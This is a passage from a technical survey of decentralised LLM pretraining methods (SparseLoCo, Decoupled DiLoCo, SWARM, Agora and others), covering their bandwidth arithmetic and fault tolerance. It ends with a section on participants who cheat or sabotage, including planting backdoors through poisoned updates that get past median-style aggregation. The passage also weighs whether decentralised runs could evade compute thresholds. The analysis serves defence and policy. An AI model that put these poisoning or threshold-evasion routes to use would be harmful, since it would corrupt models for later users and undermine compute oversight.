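Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined all of this with DiLoCo's inner steps in a method called SparseLoCo. Node *r* has a buffer *eᵣ*, and after its H inner steps it does the following:

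eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ (add the new changes to the fading backlog)

Δ̂ᵣ = Q(Top-k(eᵣ)) (pick the k largest values and quantise them)

eᵣ ← eᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ (take what was sent out of the backlog).

The nodes then average the compressed messages, multiply the average by a step size α, and subtract the result from the shared parameters. The method uses no separate outer momentum.

For example, suppose a node has two parameters and may send one value per round, with β = 0.95 and no rounding. In the first round the changes are 0.8 and 0.5, so the node sends the 0.8 and keeps the 0.5. In the second round the changes are 0.4 and 0.2, but the kept 0.5 raises the second value to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.675, so the node sends that one. Because Q rounds the values before the node subtracts them, the buffer also keeps the rounding errors and corrects them later. The Google paper describes no such buffer, which may be why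 the Google team's 2-bit test failed while SparseLoCo works with 2-bit values.

### The arithmetic for a 72.7-billion-parameter model

Covenant AI, the startup where Sarfi works, used SparseLoCo for the run that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*. The method cuts each matrix of parameters into blocks of 64 × 64, or 4,096 values, and sends the 64 largest from each block. A receiver also has to know where in the block each value belongs. There are 4,096 = 2¹² possible positions, so the address takes 12 bits. The cost per block is therefore

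64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits,

which is 896 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter. Sending every parameter at 32 bits would take 146 times as much.

For 72.7 billion parameters, an uncompressed exchange is 291 gigabytes and a compressed one is about 2 gigabytes. At 60 megabits per second, compression cuts the upload time from nearly eleven hours to about four and a half minutes. The nodes also exchange only once every 30 steps, so each one uploads about 4,400 times less data than it would by sending uncompressed 32-bit gradients at every step.

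Addresses make up most of the remaining message. In theory, 7.4 bits per address would be enough, which would shorten the message by about a third, but Lidin and colleagues found that encodings close to that size added too much overhead.

Downloading is a bigger problem than uploading. Different nodes pick different values to send, so in this design every node downloads every other node's message and does the averaging itself. With 20 nodes and 2-gigabyte messages, each node downloads 38 gigabytes per round. With 10,000 nodes it would be about 20 terabytes, so somebody would have to add the messages together first and pass on the result.

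Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of training, on connections limited to 110 "Mb/s" up and 500 "Mb/s" down. If the unit is megabits, these figures are inconsistent, because the upload alone would take more than two minutes and the downloads about ten. Megabytes would roughly fit, which would make the connections eight times faster than most people would assume. The compression itself is not in doubt, but 70 seconds is a poor estimate of how long communication would take on household broadband.

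### What compression costs

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model, trained on 10 billion tokens by eight nodes. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both took 15 inner steps per round. The totals below are message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Share of values sent | Message | Exchanges | Total | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 100% | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
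| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

At 3.12%, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training with about a nine-hundredth of the traffic. Oddly, it also beat DiLoCo, which sends everything.

Sarfi and colleagues suspected that the error-feedback buffer served the same purpose as DiLoCo's outer momentum, since both are running totals of past changes in which older changes count for less. When they removed the outer momentum from DiLoCo, the loss rose from 2.760 to 2.868. They then gave each node its own momentum and deleted its largest entries after every exchange, much as SparseLoCo clears from its buffer whatever it has just sent, and the loss fell to 2.761. This supports their explanation of why the buffer can replace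 momentum, but it doesn't fully explain why SparseLoCo performs better.

DeMo (decoupled momentum), from Nous Research, instead has the nodes communicate after every step, as in ordinary data parallelism. Each node keeps its own momentum and sends only the largest components, which DeMo finds by first applying a discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression. The remaining components accumulate on the node. The messages are tiny, but there are 15 times as many as in SparseLoCo, and each time the nodes have to wait for data to cross the internet.

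DeMo has the worst loss of the five in the table, but the inventors of a rival method ran the comparison. DeMo's loss was also worse when it sent more data (2.86 at 3.12%), which is strange enough to suggest that the test did not show it at its best.

### Sending while the chips work

DiLoCo cuts the total amount of data but still sends it in bursts. The link sits idle for hundreds of steps, then every node sends an entire model at once while its chips do nothing. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) fixes both problems. It divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them in turn, so with 24 fragments and 24 steps per round, the nodes exchange one fragment at every step. The nodes keep training during each exchange and apply the combined update when it arrives a few steps later. The update is then slightly out of date, but this makes little difference to the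 model if the delay is short. Epoch AI estimates that the method, including its use of 4-bit values, needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of plain data parallelism.

Streaming DiLoCo still needs all the nodes to stay in step, so one broken machine delays the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that requirement. It divides the chips into independent groups called learners, each with a full copy of the model. A central program called the syncer runs on ordinary processors and keeps the master copy. Each learner trains at its own pace without waiting for the others.

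When a fragment's turn comes, the syncer needs replies from only a minimum number of learners, the quorum. In most of the experiments the quorum was one. If there is time to spare before the update is due, the syncer waits a little longer to let more learners in. It then averages their changes, giving each learner a weight of

tokens × (tokens ÷ steps),

counted since that learner last received the fragment. A learner that has got through half as many steps with batches of the same size therefore counts half as much.

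A learner that drops out briefly continues from its old parameters when it returns, and fresh fragments from the syncer gradually overwrite them. After a long absence, it copies the parameters and optimiser state from a healthy learner. The transfer can be slow, so the returning learner saves the updates that arrive during it and applies them at the end. It may be at most one full round out of date when it rejoins.

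The Decoupled DiLoCo team tested the short extra wait by training a model on eight learners with two types of chip, the slowest of which ran 18% behind the fastest, and adding some random variation in speed. Waiting for all eight learners kept the chips usefully busy 84% of the time. Taking whichever learner replied first raised that to 100%, but the average score on vision tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the short extra wait, the chips stayed at 100% and the score recovered to 37.0.

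### The failure simulations

The team then simulated hardware failures on a scale that no real cluster has reached. They assumed that each chip fails about once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds on average. The simulator drew failures at random at this rate. Each one disabled the group of chips around the broken one for a random period, and regrouping the rest took tens of seconds.

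The table gives "goodput", the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. In the "elastic" version of data parallelism, the run reconfigures and continues without the missing chips instead of waiting for them.

| Simulated chips | Average gap between failures | Data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | Decoupled, 8 learners | Decoupled, 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
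| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The decoupled system does better because a failure interrupts one learner instead of the whole cluster. With eight learners and up to 1.2 million chips, at least one was always training.

To test whether the simulated failures harmed the model, the team replayed them during real training runs on far fewer chips, shrinking the batch whenever a simulated group went missing. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight learners averaged 69.8 on text tests, both without failures and with those simulated for a 1.2-million-chip cluster. Ordinary data parallelism without failures scored 70.1. The vision scores were just as close. In smaller runs, 16 learners did slightly worse than eight. The team expects larger models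 and more data to fix this.

The team also ran one test with a 12-billion-parameter model and eight learners spread across the United States. It ran about as fast as the same training in one data centre. Data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower, though the team calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved bandwidth for it.

This is good evidence that a run can survive constant churn, but weaker evidence about volunteers, because one company owned all the machines and ran the syncer, and nobody was trying to cheat. The bandwidth needed is getting closer to what ordinary connections provide. In the team's simulations, two sites training a 5-billion-parameter model with five-second steps and 4-bit messages need only 80 megabits per second to keep their chips busy 90% of the time.

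### The penalty for many copies

Every experiment so far has used at most a few dozen copies of the model, and nearly all the careful ones used eight or fewer. A volunteer network might have thousands. Epoch AI calls the loss of performance with more copies a key weakness of DiLoCo. It estimates that a developer using eight copies needs 1.5 times as much compute to get the same model as with one copy, and suggests that with 10,000 copies they would need about six times as much.

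The 1.5 is Epoch AI's reading of the losses that Charles and colleagues measured, and it is possible to check it roughly. They fitted the formula

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116),

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of copies. More copies raise the loss and more parameters lower it. To keep the loss constant, N has to grow in proportion to M^(0.0116/0.0985), or M^0.118. These models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of N, or as M^0.236. For eight copies that gives a factor of 1.63. The losses actually measured at 2.4 billion parameters (2.317 with one copy, 2.351 with eight) give about 1.34. Epoch AI's 1.5 is a fair middle value.

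Extrapolating to 10,000 means assuming that every further eightfold increase multiplies the penalty by the same factor of 1.5. Since 10,000 is 8 to the power of 4.43, the total is 1.5^4.43, or about 6. Epoch AI itself calls this a naive calculation. The result is also sensitive to the starting factor. A factor of 1.34 gives a total of a bit less than 4, and 1.63 gives almost 9.

The true figure could be lower, because the penalty shrinks as models grow. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than with data parallelism at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion, and a run with 10,000 copies would presumably train a far larger model. Charles and colleagues also found that their simple formula predicted new results less well than one in which the effect of extra copies depends on model size. Better averaging helps too. With 16 learners, the Decoupled DiLoCo team got clearly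 better models by averaging the length and direction of the changes separately, which keeps the combined step from shrinking as copies are added.

But it could also be higher. In the original DiLoCo experiments, going from 8 copies to 64 used eight times as much compute and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Batch size is part of the reason. In Charles and colleagues' fit, the best total batch size grows roughly with the cube root of the number of copies. Going from 8 copies to 10,000 would make the best batch 11 times bigger but divide it among 1,250 times as many nodes, so each node would have less than a hundredth as much text to work on per step. Each node would then either finish its inner steps sooner and have to communicate more often, or use a batch that is too large and waste some of its compute. A constant factor for every eightfold increase may not capture this at all.

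So "about 6" is best read as a guess that could easily be off by a factor of two or more in either direction. Rahman's estimates of what it would cost to evade compute limits depend on a similar extrapolation. If the guess is roughly right, such a network would be expensive but not impossible, and a decentralised run that reached a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model only about as good as one trained with 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data centre.

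The evidence is much stronger for runs with very few copies. In November 2026 the company Core Automation trained a model of about 32 billion parameters at two sites 9,000 miles apart. A signal in optical fibre needs at least 72 milliseconds to cover that distance, which hardly matters if the sites exchange updates every few minutes. If each site held one full copy, Charles and colleagues' results would predict almost no loss of quality. The run is encouraging for companies with two or three distant data centres, but it provides little information about training by 10,000 volunteers.

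The penalty depends on the number of copies of the model, not the number of chips, so a network can reduce it by using fewer, larger nodes. Covenant AI did this by expecting every participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Large models usually need large nodes anyway. One copy of a 72.7-billion-parameter model takes up more than a terabyte of memory during training, far more than the graphics card in any home computer has. People with ordinary machines could help train a model of this size only if each machine held just a piece of it.

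## Splitting one model across unreliable machines

Training a 72.7-billion-parameter model split evenly across 60 machines takes only about 19 gigabytes of memory on each, plus room for activations. A high-end gaming card has that much. But people switch their computers off. If each machine is online 95% of the time and they fail independently, all 60 are online together only about 5% of the time. If four machines hold each of the 60 pieces, at least one copy of every piece is available 99.96% of the time.

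Researchers have split models either by expert, where each token needs only a few experts, or by layer, where every token must pass through all the layers.

### Experts on volunteers' computers

In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) proposed Learning@home, a system for between a thousand and a million ordinary PCs. They assumed home connections of 100 megabits per second and expected 5–20% of the machines to fail at least once a day. The system is built from Decentralized Mixture of Experts layers, whose experts run on different volunteers' machines.

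An ordinary mixture of experts scores every expert for every input, which would be hopeless with a million experts that come and go. Ryabinin and Gusev instead give each expert an address on a grid. A grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns has about a million addresses, but the gating function (the router) only has to calculate 2,048 scores, one for each row and one for each column. The score of expert *f* for input *x* is the sum

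g(x, f) = g₀(x)[u₀] + g₁(x)[u₁],

where u₀ and u₁ are the expert's row and column. A search then finds the *k* highest-scoring experts without adding up every pair. The grid has spare addresses, so new volunteers can contribute new experts midway through training.

To find the machine that holds a given expert, Learning@home uses a distributed hash table, a directory whose entries are scattered among the participants. BitTorrent uses the same kind of directory. Each machine knows the location of only a few others, and the number of requests per lookup grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Machines regularly announce which experts they hold and save the experts' weights in the same directory, so that a new machine can take over from one that has disappeared.

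The machine in charge of a batch sends the input to the chosen experts and takes a weighted average of their outputs. If an expert does not respond in time, the machine leaves it out and rescales the other weights to add up to one, so training continues with a slightly different output. For example, if four experts have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second one fails, the remaining weights become 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

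Waiting for replies would leave the machines idle, so each processes hundreds of batches at once, and experts update their parameters as soon as gradients arrive. Some of those gradients are stale, meaning they were computed with parameters that have since changed. Ryabinin and Gusev argue that staleness does less harm in a mixture of experts, because two inputs will usually go to different experts.

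The experiments on Learning@home were very small. The speed test divided 224 identical blocks among four gaming GPUs and added artificial delays. Learning@home kept nearly all of its speed with delays approaching 200 milliseconds, while an ordinary pipeline slowed down badly. Three rented GPUs in the eastern US, the western US and western Europe gave similar results. Another test checked whether models still learned despite delays, by training networks to recognise handwritten digits with an average delay of one second per batch. The delay impaired learning less in the mixtures of experts than in an ordinary network, and least in the largest mixture.

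Ryabinin and Gusev also trained a small language model with 256 experts, one-second delays and a 10% chance that an expert would not respond. The failures slightly improved the result. Their explanation is that randomly losing experts stopped the model from memorising its small training set, so the benefit would probably disappear with more data.

The directory looks like a more serious obstacle to deep models. Finding the best four experts took 0.32 seconds with 100 nodes and 0.76 seconds with 10,000. Each layer needs its own search, so with 10,000 nodes the searches for a 32-layer model would take about 24 seconds per batch, and the batch's gradients would be stale by the time they arrived.

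### Training only some of the experts

*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents SPES (Sparse Expert Synchronization), a method that combines experts with DiLoCo's infrequent synchronisation and avoids sending every token across the network. Every node stores the whole model but trains only its own experts and the shared parts that all tokens use, such as attention. At each synchronisation, the nodes average the shared parts and replace each expert with the new version from the node that trained it.

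Freezing part of the model on each node saves memory because the node does not have to store gradients or the optimiser's running averages for the frozen parameters. For a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 nodes, memory use fell from 55 to 35 gigabytes per node, which fits on a 48-gigabyte card. Traffic fell by only a third, because each node uploads just the parts it has trained but still has to download the parts trained by the other nodes.

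An expert in SPES learns only from the text on its owner's machine, because other nodes run tokens through frozen copies of it. To make up for this, Zhang and colleagues blend each expert with four similar ones every 300 steps early in training. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, blending raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 49.0 to 51.0. Centralised training scored 50.0 and DiLoCo 49.8. The gaps between the three methods are small, so they probably did about equally well.

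Zhang and colleagues say they trained the 2-billion-parameter model over internet connections, but its 16 nodes had 17-gigabit Ethernet, about 280 times faster than a typical home upload. Their main experiments also don't test what happens when the owner of an expert leaves. Because every node stores the whole model, SPES can't train a model too big for a single machine.

### Many machines for every stage

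In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues returned to pipelines. They had come to consider Learning@home too restrictive, because it works only with certain architectures and needs a connection of at least 1 gigabit per second. A pipeline works with ordinary models, but it is normally a fixed chain of machines, so the slowest machine limits the speed of the whole chain and a single failure stops it.

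SWARM assigns each stage of the pipeline to a group of machines that all hold the same layers. A small program called a trainer, which needs no GPU, takes a piece of the batch (a microbatch) and sends it through one machine from each group in turn, so each microbatch follows its own temporary pipeline. Once a group has processed enough text, its members average their gradients and update their parameters together.

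The trainer keeps a running total of the time each machine has spent on work and sends the next microbatch to the machine with the lowest total. A machine that is twice as fast therefore gets twice as much work. If a machine doesn't respond, the trainer stops using it for a few minutes and sends the microbatch to another machine in the group. Training can continue as long as every group has at least one working machine.

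Machines leave at random, so some groups shrink more than others and become bottlenecks. SWARM periodically checks the queues at every stage. A machine from the least busy group then moves to the busiest one and downloads that group's parameters.

### Why wider models are easier on the network

A layer with *n* inputs and *n* outputs has an *n* × *n* matrix of weights. Each token takes about n² multiplications, but the layer sends only *n* numbers per token to the next stage. The arithmetic per number sent is therefore n² ÷ n = n, which grows in proportion to the width of the layer. For a batch of *n* tokens, the arithmetic is n³ and the traffic is n², which is why Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law.

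A real transformer layer (the standard building block of language models) has about 12n² parameters. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, or 72n² operations per token. For each token, a machine in the middle of the pipeline sends *n* activations forward and *n* gradients back, or 4n bytes at two bytes each. That comes to 18n operations for every byte sent.

The table shows this calculation for a 512-token sequence with one layer per machine. The last row shows how busy Ryabinin and colleagues' V100s, which are older data-centre GPUs, were with 500 megabits per second of bandwidth.

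| | Width 4,096 | Width 12,288 (as in GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the layer | 201 million | 1.8 billion |
| Operations | 0.62 trillion | 5.6 trillion |
| Data sent | 8.4 MB | 25 MB |
| Time to send it | 0.13 seconds | 0.40 seconds |
| Operations per second of sending | 4.6 trillion | 13.8 trillion |
| Measured GPU utilisation | 32% | 82% |

The wider layer sends three times as much data but does nine times as much arithmetic. This should have raised utilisation from 32% to about 59% if the GPUs never calculated while sending, or to 96% if calculating and sending overlapped perfectly. The measured 82% falls between the two, so the law describes real hardware fairly well.

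Widening the layers doesn't remove the effect of distance. With a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly the delay between continents, utilisation fell to 60% for the wide layer and 15% for the narrow one. The wide layer also needs about 29 gigabytes of memory for training, more than most gaming cards have. Faster chips reduce the advantage too, because a chip that calculates ten times faster needs data ten times faster to stay equally busy.

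The law applies only to traffic between stages. Traffic from averaging gradients within a group still grows with n², as the arithmetic does.

### SWARM's main experiment

Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 rented T4s, low-power GPUs that the cloud provider could take back at any time. For comparison, they trained the same model with data parallelism on 128 A100s, which are much faster. The model learned at a similar rate per step in both runs.

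The model had an unusual design that made it easy to distribute. Its 48 layers shared three sets of parameters, one per stage, so it had only 1 billion parameters but needed as much arithmetic as a model with 13 billion. With this design, the T4s ran at 92% of the speed they would have had on an infinitely fast network, compared with 46% for a standard transformer.

To test rebalancing, the team simulated the pipeline using a 32-hour record of machines joining and leaving the run. Without rebalancing, the pipeline averaged 83% of the best possible speed, but only 45% in the final hour, after the groups had become very uneven. Moving one machine every five minutes raised the average to 96% and the final hour to 89%.

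### Compressing the signals between stages

Home connections are too slow even for SWARM. It sent activations at 8 bits and reused its parameters, but each T4 still had to upload at 318 megabits per second to stay busy, about five times the typical home speed.

The methods used to compress gradients in data parallelism don't carry over to activations. Errors in a compressed activation pass into the next layer and build up through the model, whereas a gradient that has lost some detail only makes one update slightly worse. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) tried three standard methods on the activations of an eight-layer model, which failed to train with any of them at 100-times compression.

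Ramasinghe and colleagues at Alexander Long's startup Pluralis instead changed the model to make its activations easy to compress. In a transformer, every token has a running vector of *d* numbers. It starts as the token's embedding, which represents the word, and each layer adds to it. Two matrices in each layer, the output projections, determine what the layer can add. Pluralis forces the output projections in all layers to use the same *k* directions. The total that the layers have added is then a combination of those directions, so *k* numbers describe it exactly.

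For example, suppose the vectors have three numbers and layers can only add multiples of (1, 1, 0). A token starts as (5, 2, 7) and after several layers becomes (8, 5, 7). The layers have added (3, 3, 0), so the sending machine transmits a single number, 3. The receiving machine looks up (5, 2, 7) in its own copy of the starting embeddings and adds (3, 3, 0) to recover the full vector.

In the main experiments, *d* was 4,096 and *k* was 40, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 102. The gradients sent back need only the same 40 directions, because the earlier layers cannot change the vector in any other direction.

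Confining the embeddings to the 40 directions as well made the model noticeably worse, so each token has a full-width embedding that stays fixed during training, plus a trainable part confined to those directions. The other matrices in each layer are unconstrained. The 40 directions can also shift slightly every 500 steps to align better with the gradients.

Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless, and the receiver does get exactly what the sender had, but the model itself is more restricted than an ordinary one. They argue that the restriction does little harm because the output projections of ordinary models come to rely on a small number of directions during training anyway.

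Their results support this so far. Over 80-megabit-per-second connections, a 2-billion-parameter model processed 592 tokens per second with compression and 36 without, compared with 603 in a data centre. An 8-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in North America, Europe and Asia trained as fast as the same model in one cloud region, and 13 times faster than without compression. The longest test relative to model size trained a 640-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens. Perplexity on held-out text was 12.5 with the restriction and 12.6 without it.

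There is less evidence for larger models. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Pluralis system that stores only the *k* usable columns of each restricted matrix. Its largest model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for an unrestricted model of the same shape. Pluralis compared it with a centralised run that had the same restriction, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the restriction reduces performance at that size.

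### Keeping the copies of a stage in agreement

Agora divides a model much as SWARM does, with a group of machines for each stage and trainers that send more work to the faster ones. Pluralis used it in 2026 for a public training run on outsiders' GPUs. Agora differs from SWARM most in how it keeps machines with the same layers in sync.

A single transformer layer in that run had about 310 million parameters. Sending a 32-bit gradient for each takes about 50 seconds at 200 megabits per second, and SWARM's method requires an exchange at every step. In Agora, each machine instead applies its own gradients to its own copy of the parameters. Every 20 steps, the group averages a different 5% of the parameters, so it covers all of them every 400 steps. Each averaging round takes about 2.5 seconds per layer at the same speed and runs in the background.

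Averaged over time, this is as much traffic as sending all the parameters once every 400 steps, close to DiLoCo's original schedule. Avraham and colleagues average parameters rather than gradients because parameters change slowly, so an average that arrives a few steps late is still useful. A late gradient is less useful because it was computed for an outdated version of the model.

The machines keep training while a round is under way, so simply copying in the average would erase whatever they had learned in the meantime. Each machine therefore applies only the difference:

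θ ← θ + (average − snapshot),

where the snapshot is the value it sent at the start of the round. Suppose that a parameter was 1.0 on one machine and 1.4 on another. The average is 1.2. If the first machine has moved on to 1.1 by the time the average arrives, it adds 0.2 and gets 1.3, which keeps its own progress of 0.1.

The copies of a stage differ slightly between rounds, so it matters which machine handles the backward pass. Agora's machines don't keep activations after the forward pass. Instead, the trainer stores the inputs to each stage and sends them back later, and the machine repeats its forward calculation before computing the gradients. If the trainer picks a different machine, that machine repeats the calculation with slightly different weights, and its gradients don't match the original forward pass. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, choosing the backward machine freely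 left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps than returning to the original machine. Trainers now use another machine only if the original has gone.

When a machine joins, its copy of the parameters is usually out of date by the time it finishes downloading. For its first 400 steps, the machine only receives averages, which refreshes every parameter once. It then processes text for another 100 steps to warm up its optimiser, still without affecting the averages.

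The design is only partly decentralised. In the public run, Pluralis's own machines held the first and last stages and did all the averaging. If a machine drops out while it is averaging, the whole group misses part of that round, so Avraham and colleagues did not assign averaging to contributors. The run therefore tested unreliable machines mainly in the middle stages, where a failure does the least damage.

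### How much unevenness and failure the training tolerates

Avraham and colleagues did most of their stress tests on the 1-billion-parameter model, with four stages and up to 16 machines per stage. In one run, they slowed some connections until the fastest machines processed about ten times as many samples as the slowest. Machines also joined and left about 87 times each. The loss stayed close to that of a run with equal machines and no departures.

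They then brought in 36 machines with a delay of 80 milliseconds, which made some averaging rounds take more than four and a half minutes. Seven of the 36 failed so often that they removed themselves from the run. The loss fell more slowly during this period, then faster again afterwards.

All the machines had the same GPU, so the ten-to-one difference in workload came from the network. This is good evidence that averaging can cope with copies of the model that have learned from very different amounts of text. The experiment didn't test GPUs with different amounts of memory.

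Another run kept the workloads equal and made machines fail during averaging, either by hanging until the time limit or by disconnecting partway through. The failures became more frequent as the run went on. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed each round, and recovered as the faulty ones left. This threshold comes from a single run with one model size, so it could be quite different in other runs.

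A machine that leaves does less harm than one that stays but keeps missing the averages. If it stays, its weights drift from those of the rest of its group while trainers continue to send text through it, so it passes increasingly odd activations and gradients to the other stages. Agora's machines therefore shut themselves down after failing two of any three consecutive averaging rounds.

### Planning routes around crashes

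SWARM's trainers look only one stage ahead. A machine that is quick to reach may have poor connections to everything after it, and a trainer has no way of knowing. Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Go With The Flow*, treat routing as a minimum-cost flow problem, the kind that logistics companies solve to move as many goods as possible at the lowest total cost. The cost of going from machine *i* to machine *j* is

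average computing time of the two machines + average delay of the link + (size of message ÷ average bandwidth).

No machine needs a map of the whole network. Starting from the last stage, each machine tells those in the stage before it how long work takes to get from it to the end. Those machines choose the fastest option with room for more work, add the time for their own link and pass the total back to the stage before them. Machines in the same stage can then swap partners. If one link takes 3 units of time and another takes 8, they will swap if that makes both take 6. The total rises from 11 to 12, but work moves faster because the slowest link sets the pace. The machines sometimes accept a swap that makes things worse, which helps them escape arrangements that no single swap can improve.

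The system also repeats less work when a machine crashes during the backward pass. According to Blagoev and colleagues, SWARM has to send the microbatch through the whole pipeline again. Their machines instead record each microbatch's route. When a machine on that route disappears, the last working machine before the gap sends its activations to a spare machine, which repeats only the missing stage.

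They compared the two systems using 18 simulated machines of unequal capacity in six stages. The table shows the average minutes per microbatch.

| Chance of a machine crashing or rejoining, per iteration | SWARM | Go With The Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 4.53 | 2.45 |
| 20% | 5.36 | 3.47 |

SWARM's 4.53 minutes has a standard deviation of 4.08 across iterations, so the saving of nearly half at 10% is imprecise. When all the machines were equal and none crashed, SWARM was slightly faster. The network ran on five GPUs with artificial delays.

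An iteration lasted several minutes, so a 10% crash rate per iteration is far higher than the 5–20% per day that Ryabinin and Gusev expected from volunteers. The saving of about a quarter without crashes is probably a better guide to what a more reliable network would gain. Blagoev and colleagues also assume that no stage loses all its machines and that nobody deliberately sends false results.

### Experts or layers

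| | Learning@home | SPES | Pipelines (SWARM, Agora) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per node | The experts it hosts | The whole model, with gradients and optimiser data for only part of it | One stage |
| Traffic | Several vectors per token in every layer | Trained parts up and everyone else's parts down, once per round | One vector per token at each stage boundary, plus averaging within the stage |
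| If a node fails | Trainers leave its experts out | Not tested in the main experiments | Another copy of the stage takes over |

Splitting a model by experts handles machine failures better than splitting it into pipeline stages. Losing an expert changes a few outputs slightly, and no machine has to repeat any work. A pipeline can't skip a stage, so it needs several copies of each stage and a way to redo lost work.

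Pipelines use far less bandwidth than Learning@home. In a 32-layer model with four experts per layer, Learning@home sends each token's vector to four machines and back in every layer, for a total of 256 transfers on the forward pass. A seven-stage pipeline needs only six transfers, or 12 if a trainer relays them as in Agora, and subspace compression makes each one about a hundred times smaller. For home connections, this saving matters more than graceful failure, at least while spare machines are available. The largest mixtures of experts might need both methods, because even one layer can be too big for a home computer.

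Pipelines also reduce the compute penalty for training many copies. Under Epoch AI's rough rule, training 10,000 copies takes six times the compute. In a pipeline of 100 stages, 10,000 machines would hold only 100 copies, and the same rule gives a factor of about 2.5. Nobody has measured whether the rule holds for Agora's averaging method, but Avraham and colleagues avoided adding machines to their busiest stage because they expected more copies to drift further apart.

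Long pipelines also add delay. In Agora, every microbatch returns to its trainer after each stage. With 100 stages and a round trip of 80 milliseconds, a microbatch would spend 16 seconds in transit over the forward and backward passes. More trainers can keep the machines busy in the meantime, but each one adds to the load on the shared directory, which gets disproportionately slower as it grows. The longest pipeline that trained a model in these experiments was Ramasinghe and colleagues', with 32 stages.

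## Cheating, sabotage and control in runs open to strangers

The rest of the network can work around a machine that crashes and stops sending data, but a machine whose owner is cheating keeps sending data that may look normal. This matters most in runs that strangers can join, particularly if they earn money for taking part.

### How participants can cheat

The easiest way to cheat is to send made-up numbers and collect the reward. Copying is harder to spot. In Covenant AI's runs, participants could all see one another's updates, so a cheater could download someone else's and submit it before the deadline. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) also describes people who register several times and upload the same update under each name.

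A checker could repeat some of the work and compare the results. However, two machines running the same layer on the same data can get slightly different results because they round differently or add numbers in a different order. As Long points out, the checker therefore has to accept small discrepancies.

Saboteurs may not care about payment. Some want to ruin the model with corrupted updates, and others want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. A backdoor is more dangerous to later users because the model behaves normally in ordinary tests.

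### Why a plain average fails

Computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it might send anything, through malice or malfunction. Suppose four honest nodes propose changing one parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a saboteur proposes −100.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average all five values | −19.2 |
| Median | Take the middle value | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest, average the rest | 0.97 |
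| Clipped mean | Limit every value to between −2 and 2, then average | 0.4 |

With a plain mean, the saboteur can produce any result by choosing the right number. Blanchard and colleagues observed in a 2017 paper, cited by Long, that this is true of every linear way of combining updates. The other three rules limit the effect of one extreme value.

Robust rules such as the median work less well against a saboteur who avoids extremes. Real gradients are noisy, so honest nodes often disagree. Suppose three honest nodes send −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.2, and two saboteurs both send −0.5. The median is now −0.5, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction, and nobody can tell the saboteurs' values from an honest one. Long notes that robust rules tend to slow training down, and that researchers have devised attacks that make the resulting models practically useless despite the rules'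 mathematical guarantees. One of the guarantees he surveys covers only networks in which at most about 9% of nodes are malicious, and a saboteur who can register under many names may exceed that.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines clipping with checks by other participants. Participants can also accuse a checker of lying. The team tested this on ALBERT-large, a small language model, using 16 cloud machines with one GPU each. Every machine in that kind of system holds the whole model, and Long found that such defences do not carry over to a model split between machines.

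### Pipelines are harder to protect

In a single pipeline, each machine receives activations from only one predecessor, so it has nothing to compare them with. Adding pipelines is only of limited help, because each processes different text and activations from honest machines vary a lot with the text.

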